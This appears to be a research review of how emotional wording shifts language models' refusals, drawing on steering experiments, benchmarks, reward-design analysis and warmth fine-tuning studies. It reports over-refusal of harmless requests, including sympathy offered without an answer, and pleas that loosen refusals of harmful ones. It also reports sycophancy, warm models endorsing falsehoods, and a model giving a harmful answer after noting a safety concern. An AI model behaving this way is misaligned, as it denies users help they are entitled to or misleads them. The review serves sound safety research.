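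Putting the distress into the request itself made explicit refusals rare, but over a quarter of each model's replies offered sympathy and no answer. In total, the models left about a third of the harmless requests unanswered, compared with 23 percent for Llama and 14 percent for Qwen when the distress came first. The rewriting may have caused some of this increase by making the requests less clear, and there was no calm rewriting for comparison. Still, real users probably mix their feelings into their questions more often than they state them separately, so sympathy without an answer may be more common in practice than explicit refusal.

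### The shift inside the model

Miao and colleagues also examined whether distress changes the internal activity that precedes a refusal. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether a model would refuse a calm request from its internal activity $h$ just before the reply. The probe separated refusals from answers almost perfectly. Its weights define a direction $w$, and the position of a request along that direction is

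$$q(h) = \frac{w^{\top}h}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across calm requests. A higher $q$ means that the activity looks more like the activity before a refusal. On average, distress raised $q$ for harmless requests by 0.16 on Llama and 0.21 on Qwen. For harmful requests it barely moved, changing by −0.04 and +0.01.

The probe predicts a refusal when $q$ exceeds some threshold $\tau$. A shift of size $\delta$ therefore turns an answer into a refusal only if

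$$\tau - \delta < q \leq \tau$$

A shift of a fifth of a standard deviation matters only for requests that were already close to the refusal threshold. Harmless requests that sound dangerous are likely to be close to it, whereas a request for a soup recipe should be far below it.

The internal shifts were similar in the two models, but the first-token score, which compares refusing and compliant openings, rose by 0.73 on Llama and by 3.23 on Qwen. Qwen's increase means the odds of a refusing opening were about 25 times higher. Most of that increase may reflect more sympathetic replies, since sympathy and refusal can begin with the same word. The score overstated refusals on Llama. It favoured refusal for 108 of the 128 harmless requests written in a distressed tone, but the model refused only 25.

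To test whether the internal shift causes refusals, the researchers altered the models' internal activity directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many separate features, and selected the 32 features most closely aligned with the refusal direction. Steering the activity toward refusal along these features raised the refusal rate for calm, harmless requests from 18 to 33 percent on Llama and from 6 to 13 percent on Qwen. Steering the other way lowered the rate to under 4 percent on both models. Steering along randomly chosen features had much smaller effects, so the selected features influence refusal.

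Another test took the average shift that distress had produced in the 32 features and subtracted only that from the distressed requests. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 22.9 to 18.8 percent, compared with 21.4 and 22.9 percent under two random controls of the same size. Llama's rate fell by half a percentage point, or one request. This part of the shift therefore seems to cause about a quarter of the extra refusals that the phrase rule counts in Qwen. The 32 features carry 59 percent of the shift along the refusal direction in Qwen and 30 percent in Llama, so activity outside them could cause the remaining refusals.

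Amplifying the correction twentyfold on Llama and tenfold on Qwen brought both refusal rates down to 7.3 percent. On Llama, it also cut refusals after calm openings from 18 to 4 percent, so it reduced refusals in general. On Qwen, refusals after calm openings hardly changed, which is better evidence that the correction targets something specific to distress. However, the amplified correction also led Qwen to answer four harmful requests instead of one.

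### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activated a person feels). In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for both dimensions inside Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. For each of 27 emotions, they averaged a model's internal activity over texts expressing that emotion and subtracted the average for neutral texts. They then found the directions along which these differences varied with valence and arousal.

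Steering Llama toward higher arousal made it refuse less, and steering it toward lower arousal made it refuse more. On one set of harmful requests, moderate steering lowered the refusal rate from 86.5 percent to 59.5 percent or raised it to 93.5 percent. Steering in random directions changed the rate by no more than two or three percentage points. Stronger steering had far larger effects, but much of the resulting text was abnormal. Valence affected refusals less consistently. Higher arousal also made Llama more likely to agree with users' stated opinions, so refusal and agreement may partly depend on the same internal activity.

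These results seem to conflict with those for distress, which is unpleasant but high in arousal and so should reduce refusals. However, an emotional sentence may not shift a model's internal activity in the direction a person would expect. When Sun and colleagues placed 15 bleak sentences, such as "Your career is completely ruined", before requests, every sentence lowered both valence and arousal inside the model. The largest shift came with a 30 percent increase in refusals. These sentences describe losses, which are closer to sadness than to panic, and they are addressed to the model, so they don't directly test how it responds to a frightened user.

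Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the two dimensions. Adding the vector for any one of six emotions raised refusals of harmful requests from 86.5 percent to between 92.5 and 98.5 percent at the highest strength reported. The six included joy and excitement, which are pleasant and activated and should therefore have lowered refusals. The way the researchers constructed the vectors suggests a possible reason. The vector for an emotion $e$ is the average activity for texts expressing it, $\bar h_e$, minus the average for neutral texts, $\bar h_{\text{neutral}}$. If $\bar h_{\text{all}}$ is the average over all the emotions, then

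$$\bar h_e - \bar h_{\text{neutral}} = (\bar h_e - \bar h_{\text{all}}) + (\bar h_{\text{all}} - \bar h_{\text{neutral}})$$

The first bracket varies between emotions, and the second is the part they all share. Sun and colleagues removed the shared part before they looked for valence and arousal, so their two directions may not capture it. If the shared part pushes toward refusal, emotional text could make refusals more likely, even though arousal on its own makes them less likely. Steering with the shared part alone would test this.

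Sun and colleagues propose that emotional steering works by changing which words a model is likely to use, which they call lexical mediation. In the model's internal representation, typical refusal words such as "can't" lie toward the unpleasant, low-arousal end, while "Here" and "Yes" lie toward the pleasant end. When they froze the scores of 21 such words throughout the reply, Llama's refusal rate fell from 86.5 to 26 percent. Freezing the scores of 21 random words had no effect.

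That experiment shows that Llama needs those words to refuse, which is unsurprising because a refusal consists largely of them. It is weaker evidence that emotion acts only through them. Even with the words' scores frozen, slightly lower arousal raised the refusal rate from 26 to 44 percent, perhaps because the steering had altered the scores before the researchers froze them.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, steered Qwen3-8B along valence, arousal and the sense of being in control. The model's behaviour did not change steadily with the strength of the steering, and some emotional settings made it safer.

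### Larger models and more ordinary requests

The evidence on larger models concerns personal disclosures rather than expressions of emotion. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 176 multi-step tasks that required tools, in both harmless and harmful versions. Each task came with no information about the user, a short biography of a project coordinator who likes books and films, or the same biography plus "I have a mental health condition."

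Opus 4.5 refused 27.8 percent of the harmless tasks without a biography, 38.1 percent with the ordinary biography and 46.0 percent with the disclosure. More than half of the increase came from details unrelated to mental health. Most models also refused more of the harmful tasks. GPT-5.2's rate, for example, rose from 48.9 to 52.8 to 59.1 percent across the same three conditions. The additional effect of the disclosure was usually modest and not consistently significant. In a smaller test on three models, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness did not reliably have the same effect, which is some evidence that the models were responding to mental health in particular.

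Models rarely refuse ordinary questions explicitly. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, GPT-5.4 explicitly refused 0.06 percent of open-ended questions, GPT-4o refused 0.44 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. These questions had no emotional additions, but even if distress more than tripled the refusal rate, as the phrase rule suggests for Qwen, GPT-5.4 would refuse only about one question in 500. Someone frightened about taking ibuprofen and paracetamol together is therefore unlikely to be refused outright.

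Incomplete help is a more realistic concern. *DistressBench* (2026) evaluated 25 leading models on conversations in which users disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The median model scored 94.5 percent on avoiding harmful content but 70.3 percent on providing resources that the user could act on. In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one practical step that clinicians had specified. The benchmark had no calm versions of the same conversations, so it cannot establish whether emotional wording caused these omissions. It also shows why a direct answer is not always the best reply to a distressed user. Recommending a crisis service may be the most important part of a reply to someone at risk, although it is unhelpful when it replaces an answer about how to plot a novel.

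### Pleas in support of a rule

A user can also put emotional emphasis behind a rule. Researchers at Anthropic tried this in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023). They asked Claude 2.0 to make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, while varying the person's age, race and gender. Their discrimination score is essentially the difference in the log odds of a favourable decision between a group $g$ and a baseline, a 60-year-old white man:

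$$D_g = \log\frac{P_g(\text{yes})}{P_g(\text{no})} - \log\frac{P_0(\text{yes})}{P_0(\text{no})}$$

If the baseline person had a 50 percent chance of a yes, a score of 1 would mean a 73 percent chance for someone in the other group. Without intervention, the model tended to favour women and non-white people and disfavour older people.

Tamkin and colleagues ended some prompts with a plea that began "It is really important to me" and asked that demographic characteristics not influence the decision. They used "really" once, twice or four times. The interventions generally reduced discrimination, but they describe two others as especially effective, telling the model that discrimination is illegal and telling it to ignore the demographic details. Both lowered the average discrimination score to about 0.15 while keeping the decisions highly correlated with the original ones.

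The pleas therefore show that models can follow a rule more closely when a prompt uses emotional emphasis. They don't show that the emphasis helped, because every plea also stated the rule. In the same study, rewriting the questions in the voice of a nervous, emotional decision-maker increased discrimination, while rewriting them as a formal list of facts reduced it. The subject of the emotional words seems to have mattered more than whether the prompt was emotional.

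The improvement from such instructions is also fragile. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested newer models with four anti-bias instructions, including a legal warning from the Anthropic study. When the prompts contained realistic details about the employer or asked for only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent between groups despite the instructions.

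### What an explanation has to account for

Emotional wording can also lead to more refusals, so an explanation that predicts only that models will follow their rules less strictly cannot account for these results. An explanation that allows for both effects has to specify in advance which wording, in which kinds of request, will make a model more likely to comply and which will make it more likely to refuse. Otherwise it would fit every outcome and predict nothing.

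An explanation of why emotional wording changes refusals does not have to assume a large change in the model. When a request is near the boundary between answering and refusing, a small effect is enough to change the outcome, and gaps in the coverage of safety training could plausibly cause one. Replies that offer sympathy but no answer may need a separate explanation, such as training the model to be warm, because they can fail without resembling a refusal. Opus 4.5 also refused more harmless tasks after reading about a project coordinator's hobbies, so part of the apparent response to emotion may be a response to any personal information.

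## The two explanations stated exactly

Nouha Dziri, a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, gave two explanations in a TechCrunch article of 23 February 2024. According to the news digest Best of AI, she suggested that emotional prompts might work because of "objective misalignment" or because of a mismatch between a model's general training and its safety training. Both are about rules, so they can explain why a refusal disappears when a user pleads, but not why a model would solve more mathematics problems.

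Seven months earlier, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) had proposed a very similar pair of causes to explain why deliberate attempts to defeat safety training succeed. The first is competing objectives, where what a model learned from pretraining and instruction following conflicts with its safety goals. The second is mismatched generalization, where a request falls outside the safety data but within the much wider range of the pretraining text, so the model can answer it but hasn't been trained to refuse it.

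Competing objectives and objective misalignment are nearly the same idea, but competing objectives is broader. It covers conflicts between safety and anything the model learned earlier, including how to continue text, whereas objective misalignment concerns only the reward for being helpful. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective. Their example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, whose objective penalised departures from the earlier model and also rewarded the model for continuing to predict pretraining text well. Even safety training therefore traded safety against staying close to the earlier model. They infer that larger models will not remove this conflict, and that mismatched generalization may get worse as models acquire abilities that safety training does not yet cover. They acknowledge that the support for these hypotheses is indirect, because the developers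 of the models they tested had not published the details of training.

### The odds of complying

One equation can express both explanations and the learned-pattern explanation. It starts from the ideal outcome of preference training, in which the model $\pi^{*}$ gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. As before, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability, $r$ is the reply's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this formula by maximising the average score minus the penalty. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution (*Exponential families from a single KL identity*, 2026).

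Suppose that a model can respond to a harmful request in only two ways, by complying ($C$) or refusing ($R$). Dividing one probability by the other removes the constant that makes probabilities add up to one:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(C \mid x)}{\pi^{*}(R \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(R \mid x)}\; e^{\left(r(x,C) - r(x,R)\right)/\beta}$$

Suppose also that the score is the sum of a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$. Taking logarithms then gives

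$$\ell(x) = \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) + \frac{\Delta h(x)}{\beta} + \frac{\Delta s(x)}{\beta}$$

The left side, $\ell(x)$, is the log-odds of complying after training, and $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the same quantity for the reference model. $\Delta h(x) = h(x,C) - h(x,R)$ is how much higher complying scores than refusing on helpfulness, and $\Delta s(x) = s(x,C) - s(x,R)$ is the corresponding difference for safety. For a harmful request, $\Delta s(x)$ is negative because complying is less safe than refusing. The probability of complying is $1/(1+e^{-\ell(x)})$.

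The terms add because rewards sit in an exponent. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) gives the general result that, for a weighted sum of rewards, the best model is proportional to the product of the best models for each reward alone, each raised to the power of its weight. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence that updates it. On a harmful request, helpfulness and safety are then conflicting evidence.

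If $\beta = 1$ and the reference, helpfulness and safety terms are +2, +1 and −6, the reference model alone would comply 88 percent of the time. Adding the helpfulness term raises that to 95 percent. Adding the safety term brings the total to −3, which lowers the compliance rate to 4.7 percent.

In this example, a stronger penalty (a larger $\beta$) makes the model less safe, because it keeps the model closer to a reference model that was inclined to comply. Doubling $\beta$ halves the helpfulness and safety terms but leaves the reference term unchanged, so the total becomes −0.5 and compliance rises to 38 percent. Halving $\beta$ makes the total −8, and compliance falls to about one reply in 3,000.

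### One shift, three possible causes

Suppose the user adds a desperate plea, changing the prompt from $x$ to $x'$, and the log-odds of complying rise by 2. Each explanation attributes the rise to a different term.

| Prompt and explanation | Reference | Helpfulness | Safety | Total | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | +2 | +1 | −6 | −3 | 4.7% |
| Emotional request, objective misalignment | +2 | +3 | −6 | −1 | 26.9% |
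| Emotional request, data mismatch | +2 | +1 | −4 | −1 | 26.9% |
| Emotional request, learned pattern | +4 | +1 | −6 | −1 | 26.9% |

A researcher who only counts compliant replies will see the rate rise from 4.7 percent to 26.9 percent in every case. A mixture would produce the same rise, for instance if the reference and helpfulness terms each rose by half a point and the safety term by one point. Collecting more replies makes the estimate of the total change more precise but does not show how much each term contributed.

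An increase in refusals could also come from a change in any of the terms. When prompts expressed distress, the number of harmless requests that Qwen3-8B left unanswered rose from about 8 to 18 of 128. If all the requests had the same log-odds of being answered, this would be a fall of 0.9 in those log-odds.

Access to the reference model helps up to a point. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the best model so that it gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities. Applied to complying and refusing, it becomes

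$$\Delta h(x) + \Delta s(x) = \beta\left[\ell(x) - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\right]$$

Subtracting one model's log-odds from the other's therefore isolates the reference term, but it yields helpfulness and safety only as a sum.

### What emotion would have to change

The usual short versions of these explanations are incomplete. For example, a model that always put helpfulness above its rules would comply with the plain request too. Objective misalignment can explain why a plea makes a difference only if the plea increases $\Delta h$, the advantage of complying over refusing, perhaps because judges mark down a refusal more severely when the user is desperate. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt leaves the best model unchanged, so giving every reply to a desperate user three extra points would have no effect.

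The data-mismatch explanation also needs an added assumption, because safety data is narrower than pretraining data in many ways, most of them unrelated to emotion. The explanation applies only if safety training covers the plain version of a harmful request better than the emotional version, so that $\Delta s$ moves toward zero when the plea is added. The learned-pattern explanation requires that pleading raises $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$, meaning that the reference model was already more likely to comply with a desperate person than with a calm one.

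Stated this way, all three predict more compliance with harmful requests. Refusals of harmless requests require at least one term to move in the other direction. Uneven safety data could cause this if most training examples with distressed users called for a refusal, since distress might then make $\Delta s$ more negative even when the request was harmless. But this is a different claim from saying that emotional requests are missing from the data.

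In a weaker form of objective misalignment, emotion has no effect on the helpfulness term. Too large a reward for helpfulness could leave a model close to the boundary, where a push from any source noticeably changes its behaviour. Starting from −3, a push of 2 raises compliance by 22 percentage points, but starting from −6, it raises compliance by only 1.6 points, from 0.2 to 1.8 percent. Training that overvalues helpfulness would then explain why the model is sensitive to pushes in general, but the effect of emotion would need a separate explanation.

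This also affects how much can be concluded from a null result. Under distress, for example, Llama-3.1-8B answered none of 128 harmful requests and Qwen3-8B answered one. If distress had raised the log-odds of compliance from −6 to −4 on every request, and the model sampled its replies from its probabilities, the expected number of compliant replies would be 2.3, and a count of zero or one would still occur about a third of the time.

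### Rewards that do not add up

The equation assumes that helpfulness and safety contribute separately to the score. Among published designs, OpenAI's rule-based rewards come closest to this. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) adds a safety score to the score from a reward model trained only on judgments of helpfulness. The safety score is a weighted sum of features of the reply that another language model estimates, such as the probability that the reply contains an apology or judgmental language.

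Even here, a gap in training data can distort $\Delta h$ as well as $\Delta s$, because the helpfulness judgments included no requests for potentially unsafe content, so the helpfulness score for a harmful request is an extrapolation. The rules also depend on the kind of request. For most requests that the model should decline, the ideal reply is a brief apology and a refusal. For a request about methods of self-harm, Mu and colleagues want an apology that acknowledges the user's emotional state before declining. Emotional wording that changed how the system classified a request would change the safety scores of its possible replies, even if the user were asking for the same thing.

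OpenAI later switched to multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used for GPT-5, in which each score runs from 0 to 1. A reply with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is, so a plea that made help seem more valuable could not increase the reward for a clearly unsafe answer. It could increase the reward for a borderline one. If an answer has a safety score of 0.5, raising its helpfulness from 0.6 to 0.9 raises its reward from 0.30 to 0.45, which exceeds the 0.40 for a perfectly safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.4. Under this design, objective misalignment could operate only where the safety score is above 0.

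In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta switched between a safety score and a helpfulness score. Only the safety score counted if developers had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit an unsafe reply, or if the reply's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, only the helpfulness score counted. The 0.15 threshold caught 55 percent of unsafe replies on Meta's own safety test set, so an unsafe reply to an untagged prompt could go undetected and be rewarded only for helpfulness. It would then be pointless to ask whether helpfulness outweighed safety or safety training missed the request, because helpfulness decided the score as a result of the miss.

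### The reference model and the end of training

The reference term is not a pure record of human writing either. In the standard procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the reference model has already been through supervised fine-tuning, which often includes safety examples, as it did for Olmo 3. It is more accurate to divide the reference term in two:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) = \ell_{\mathrm{base}}(x) + \Delta_{\mathrm{sup}}(x)$$

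where $\ell_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the base model's log-odds of complying and $\Delta_{\mathrm{sup}}$ is the change that supervised fine-tuning made. The learned-pattern explanation is about $\ell_{\mathrm{base}}$. A gap in the supervised safety examples would appear in $\Delta_{\mathrm{sup}}$, so a shift in the reference term could equally be a case of data mismatch.

Real training also stops far short of the optimum. Meta set $\beta$ to 0.01 for the smaller Llama 2 models and 0.005 for the larger ones. At the optimum with $\beta$ at 0.01, a reply that scored just 0.1 higher than another would gain 10 in log-odds, which multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 22,000. A model trained to that point would almost always make the same choice between complying and refusing for a given prompt, and an emotional phrase would either have no visible effect or reverse the choice completely.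 But Meta trained for only 200 to 400 iterations and used separate prompts to decide when to stop. The size of each term in a finished model therefore depends on how long training lasted as well as on the scores, so the numbers in the worked example are effective values, not settings a developer chooses.

Some training omits the penalty, including the final reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). Korbak and colleagues show that the ideal result would then be a model that produces only the highest-scoring reply, regardless of the reference model. In practice, training ends before reaching that point, so the starting model still matters, but the equation no longer shows how much.

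### More than two replies

Models can also do something between complying and refusing. Yuan and colleagues train theirs to choose among a full answer, a limited answer that stays at a safe level of generality, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. The log-odds equation still holds for any two individual replies, but a comparison between whole groups has to average over the replies in each. For the group of compliant replies, the score that matters is

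$$r_C(x) = \beta \log \sum_{y \in C} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x, C)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x, C)$ is the reference model's probability for a particular compliant reply, given that it complies. This average favours high-scoring replies, and it usually cannot be split into a helpfulness part and a safety part. It can be if all the compliant replies are about equally safe, which is a poor assumption when some of them are vague and others are detailed instructions.

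Counting only answers and refusals can hide the change completely. For example, a model might answer a harmless request 80 percent of the time, refuse it 10 percent of the time, and offer sympathy but no answer the remaining 10 percent. If distress triples the weight of the sympathetic reply and leaves the other weights alone, the shares become 67, 8 and 25 percent. The model answers less often, but the odds of an answer against a refusal are still eight to one, so every term in the two-reply equation stays the same.

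### Requests that training never presented

Reward models score replies during training. When a user later sends a message, the assistant replies from what it has learned, without using a reward model. For a request unlike any training prompt, the equation can therefore describe only the reward that the assistant behaves as if it had learned.

Data mismatch covers two different failures. The reward model may give too high a score to a harmful answer to an emotional request because its own training data contained no such requests. Or it may be able to identify the answer as harmful, but the assistant complies anyway because no emotional requests came up in its training. Both failures make the effective safety term smaller. Adding emotional requests to the assistant's training prompts could fix the second failure, but if the reward model is faulty, doing so would teach the assistant to comply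 more reliably.

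## Objective misalignment: when helpfulness outweighs the rules

If the objective misalignment explanation is right, a plea works because the model has been trained to favor helping a desperate user over following a rule.

1. Judges, human or AI, prefer helpful and considerate replies to refusals.
2. An expressed need makes a refusal look worse to those judges.
3. Training on their choices gives the model a learned weight for helpfulness and another for its rules. It does not give the model a policy about which one wins.
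4. An expressed need can therefore tip the model from refusing to complying.

There is plenty of evidence that people dislike refusals, but much less that they dislike them more when the user is upset. The argument needs this second claim to explain why emotion would matter.

### How judges score refusals

On Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply, refusals rarely win. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, classified the replies in nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. Ordinary replies won 36 percent of the time. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8 percent of the time, and only 4 percent when the other model had given a normal answer. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to live data, won 16 percent of the time, so users seem to dislike ethical refusals for more than the missing answer.

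Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were more satisfied with fabricated answers than with refusals, although adding an explanation raised their rating of occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports that people also rate AI models' sympathetic replies highly, even though the replies follow a formula.

AI judges are more lenient towards refusals than human voters are. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged the same contests, and ethical refusals won 31 and 27 percent of the time, respectively. The preference formula used to train reward models can convert win and loss rates into a score gap. Leaving out ties, the human votes, with 8 percent wins and 51 percent losses, put a refusal about 1.9 points below its rival. The gap is 0.5 points with GPT-4o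 as the judge and 0.8 with Llama. These figures are rough because some of the rivals were also refusals. Still, a developer who replaces human voters with AI judges removes much of the penalty for refusing that objective misalignment depends on. Pasch suggests that the AI judges rate refusals as good behaviour because their own training rewarded them.

Arena voters are also not the people who label safety data. A developer can instruct its labellers to prefer refusals, or it can score safety separately, as OpenAI did with its rule-based rewards. The votes show what a model would learn if the developer didn't correct for users' annoyance at refusals.

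### Whether need makes a refusal look worse

The direct test would show judges the same refusal after a calm request and after a desperate one. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study in *Let Them Down Easy!*, but they varied the user's motive instead of the user's emotion. They had 480 people rate replies to neutral-sounding requests, such as one for classic jokes, while playing a user with a given motive. In the joke example, the innocent user was compiling a light-hearted book, while the malicious one wanted jokes that could offend people.

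The user's motive by itself made almost no difference to the ratings, and the type of reply mattered far more. Every kind of refusal scored below a full answer, but a vague, partial answer lowered ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal. Participants also reacted worse to refusals when playing the malicious user than when playing the innocent one, the opposite of what we would expect if having a good reason for asking made a refusal seem worse. Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that participants stayed in role, so that last result may not mean much.

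By contrast, when given the same requests, most of the five reward models, along with GPT-4o acting as a judge, favoured full or partial answers for innocent users and flat or explained refusals for malicious ones. The scores that training maximises can therefore depend heavily on what users say about themselves, as the argument requires. But these results concern stated motives, such as compiling a book, which give a reason to answer by changing what the answer is for. Distress usually gives no such reason, since it mostly changes how badly the user wants the answer.

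Information about a user's need can also lead a judge to rate advice as less safe. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and had another model rate its safety from 1 to 7. The advice scored about 5 ("safe") when the judge had no information about the user, but the same advice scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge was also given the profile of a highly vulnerable user. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) found the same tendency in real conversations from India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan, where considering the user's history raised the share rated high-risk by a factor of 1.35 to 1.64.

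Neither study scored refusals, and vulnerability in them meant circumstances such as debt, isolation and chronic illness, not a frightened tone. They still expose a gap in the argument. Suppose a plea makes refusing look worse by $a$ on helpfulness and complying look worse by $b$ on safety. The plea favours compliance only if $a > b$, but objective misalignment is usually stated as if $b$ were zero.

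There is better evidence that training can teach a model to treat some users differently once it can recognise them. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) studied an empathetic model trained on user satisfaction when only some users were seeking validation. When nothing revealed which users those were, the model became more willing to endorse everyone, although it could still tell who was at fault in the situations they described. When the relevant traits were visible, it learned to target particular users, as Williams and colleagues had found in 2025. A desperate plea makes a need visible, so a model could in principle learn to respond to it. However, the behaviour in these experiments was endorsement, which did not require breaking a safety rule.

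### A weight or a policy

*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, by the philosopher Raphaël Millière, gives the fullest defence of the claim that models only give their objectives different weights, when they need a policy for resolving conflicts between them. The paper starts from the three norms that developers commonly train for: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. These are bound to conflict. People face such conflicts too. In an example Millière borrows from the philosopher W. D. Ross, keeping a promise would mean failing to prevent a serious accident. Both duties count, but a person can weigh them in the circumstances and conclude that preventing the accident matters more.

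Millière argues that preference training gives a model nothing comparable. This training strengthens a tendency to help and a tendency to avoid harm, and when a prompt triggers both, the outcome depends on which one the wording activates more strongly. He considers the objection that models merely fail to notice when a story is implausible, and replies that the conflict would remain if the story were true. Many users who write emotional prompts really are desperate, so a model that detected every lie would still have to decide what to do for them.

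Humans also give in to pressure, as when an employee bends a security rule for a colleague with an urgent deadline. But Millière argues that the employee can stop and ask whether there is another way to help.

His diagnosis combines objective misalignment with something much closer to data mismatch, since he also argues that preference training generalises only to prompts resembling those in its data. A model could resolve a conflict badly because it gives helpfulness too much weight or because the conflict never appeared in its training, and "shallow" covers both.

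Many newer models reason before they answer, and they can be trained to consider safety policy as they do. In OpenAI's method of deliberative alignment, a model first learns from examples that refer to the relevant safety policy in their reasoning. Reinforcement learning then improves the model's reasoning, using a judge with access to the policy. The method reduced both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals in OpenAI's o1. Millière calls it promising but insufficient, noting that o1 still failed to resist 28 percent of attacks on one benchmark when testers used the most effective techniques. He also describes cases in which DeepSeek's R1 raised a safety concern in its reasoning and then gave the harmful answer anyway.

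R1 is a poor test of the reply, because its reasoning training centred on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and not on applying a safety policy. Both models are also about two years old. The more lasting difficulty is that reward also shapes the reasoning, so a model could treat a plea as one more reason to help. But a written policy can specify how much weight to give a plea. If a model reliably recalls that urgency does not change what it may disclose, the plea will have little effect. Objective misalignment therefore predicts that emotional wording will loosen refusals less in models trained to reason from a written policy.

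Recent results on emotional support look more like the effect of a general weight on agreement than of a policy about when to agree. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models on 390 conversations that invited sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved validation. An instruction to be factual made every model less sycophantic, but it also made models withhold warranted validation. A model with a good policy about when to agree should have been able to reduce its sycophancy without withholding that validation.

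### Misaligned with what?

In objective misalignment, the model does what earned high scores in training, but the scoring was flawed. The name can be confusing because much writing on AI safety uses "misaligned" for a model that pursues a goal its developers did not intend, perhaps while hiding it. Objective misalignment does not require the model to have such a goal.

The same reward might also produce sycophancy, which is a different behaviour from breaking safety rules. A model can give a desperate user forbidden instructions without agreeing with anything they believe, or tell a sad user they are right without breaking any rule. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise models for users' well-being, says that when labels reward affirmation, models learn to confuse emotional support with endorsement. The preference data only partly supports this. *From Preference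 Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large datasets and found that the preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

A bad objective is harder to distinguish from a sound one that the model has learned poorly, perhaps because training ended too soon, since the assistant's replies look the same in both cases. Someone with access to the reward model could check whether it scores a refusal higher than compliance when the user is desperate.

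### Five models trained to be warmer

The closest thing to a test of the explanation is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026). Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. They tested the models on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge.

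Warm models made more errors on all four, with average increases from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The paper's abstract and the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* both give a range of 10 to 30 points. That range must describe particular models and conditions, since the overall average increase on plain questions was 7.43 points. In one of the university's examples, the original model corrected a user who asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina, while the warm model's answer described the story as an "intriguing piece of history" supported by declassified documents.

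The researchers also added statements about the user's feelings, the stakes, or the user's relationship with the model.

| Added to the question | Extra errors in warm models, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.87 |
| Sadness only | 11.9 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| A relationship with the model | 6.55 |
| Admiration or deference only | 5.24 |

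The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals widened by 60 percent when users expressed sadness, but did not change significantly when they expressed anger or happiness. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and this difference rose to 12.1 points when users also expressed an emotion.

As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Adjusting for reply length reduced the warm models' average increase in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points, so shorter replies did not explain the increase either.

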